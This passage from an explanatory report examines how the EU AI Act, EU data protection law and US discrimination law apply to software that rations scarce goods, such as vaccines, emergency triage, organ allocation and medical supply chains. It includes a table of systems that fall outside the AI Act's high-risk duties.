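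A conventional optimizer like the vaccine agency's is therefore probably outside the Act, because people wrote its objective and limits and planners have used the method for decades. The case for excluding it would be much weaker if machine learning set the weights. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that even logistic regression meets the Act's definition.

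Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Union's list (2024) includes AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to reduce or withdraw them. It also includes AI that ranks emergency calls, dispatches ambulances and fire engines, or triages emergency patients. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a program that prioritizes patients in an emergency department is high-risk, but one that manages medical appointments is not, according to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*. RAPS, an association for medical regulation specialists, reports that some triage software may instead be high-risk because it counts as a medical device.

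None of these duties applies yet. They were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed them, as the law firm Cooley explains. Systems on the list of uses now have until December 2, 2027, and those built into regulated products such as medical devices until August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Older systems are largely exempt unless their developers change them significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

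Once the duties apply, developers will have to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much, and override them. Public bodies will also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment could reveal a bad objective, whereas an override can help only one person at a time, and only if the overseer spots the mistake.

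European data protection law covers some software that the AI Act leaves out. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they significantly affect a person, whether or not the software is AI. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The restriction might therefore still apply to a hospital where a doctor approves every ranking without really reviewing it. Guidance on human oversight from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) also covers systems built from predefined rules as well as those that learn.

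### American discrimination law and scarce treatments

Under American law, whether a decision is legal depends mainly on whom it harms rather than on the technology behind it. Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination based on race, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applied this to "patient care decision support tools", whether automated or not, so it can cover a paper flowchart for allocating ventilators as well as a machine-learning model. Since May 2025, hospitals and insurers have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use these traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

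That extra duty covers only tools that use the traits directly. SOFA may underrate Black patients through a kidney test, but it does not use race as an input, so a hospital could meet the duty and still miss the problem. The general ban still applies, but federal enforcement against unintended discrimination has weakened. An April 2025 executive order made such cases a low priority for agencies.

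Using race openly is legally risky as well. In December 2021, when antiviral pills for COVID-19 were scarce, New York State told doctors to count "non-white race or Hispanic/Latino ethnicity" as a risk factor for severe illness. A Black or Hispanic 45-year-old with no other risk factor could qualify for treatment when an equally healthy white 45-year-old could not. Utah and Minnesota had gone further and added points for race to the scores they used to allocate scarce treatments.

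Supporters of these policies pointed to much higher death rates among Black and Hispanic Americans, which age and illness did not fully explain. Opponents replied that race is a crude measure of an individual's risk, and that the Constitution allows governments to use it only for a compelling reason and when no narrower measure would work. Utah and Minnesota dropped their points in January 2022 as legal threats grew.

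New York kept its guidance, and two residents sued. Federal courts dismissed their case because neither was ill or had been refused treatment, so no court decided whether the policy was constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, but two justices wrote that any new attempt to ration treatment by race would deserve prompt review. An agency that wants to reach the worst-hit communities therefore takes less legal risk by using an index of disadvantaged places, like the one California used for vaccines.

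### Systems that the AI rules miss

Much of the software that determines who bears a shortage would not be subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties, even if an organization in the EU used it. Some of it is probably not AI under the guidelines, and some has a purpose that is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

| System | Would the high-risk duties apply in the EU? | Other duties that can reach it |
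|---|---|---|
| Conventional optimizer for vaccines or food aid | Probably not, because people wrote the formula | Equality law, data protection law, donors' conditions |
| Stock planning and delivery routing for businesses | Generally not, because these uses are not on the list | Contracts, consumer protection law |
| Hand-written scores, such as Stanford's vaccine score | Probably not | Discrimination law, including Section 1557 in the US |
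| Organ scores with survival estimates learned from data | Uncertain | Organ allocation rules, discrimination law |
| Language model that triages emergency patients or decides on public benefits | Yes, from December 2027 | Medical device, data protection and discrimination law |

These other duties can be effective. Amazon's settlement over slow deliveries in Washington, D.C., rested on consumer protection law, and nobody had to prove that the company used AI. But these laws protect particular people from particular wrongs, such as customers a company misled or patients a hospital treated worse because of a disability.

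The widest gap is in medical supply chains. When the health department issued the rule on patient-care tools, it said the rule does not cover inventory or supply chain management. The rule requires a hospital to watch for discrimination when it rations intravenous fluids among its patients, but does not cover the formula a supplier uses to ration fluids among hospitals. A hospital that Baxter left short in 2024 might have been able to complain under its contract, but a patient whose operation the hospital canceled had no contract with Baxter.
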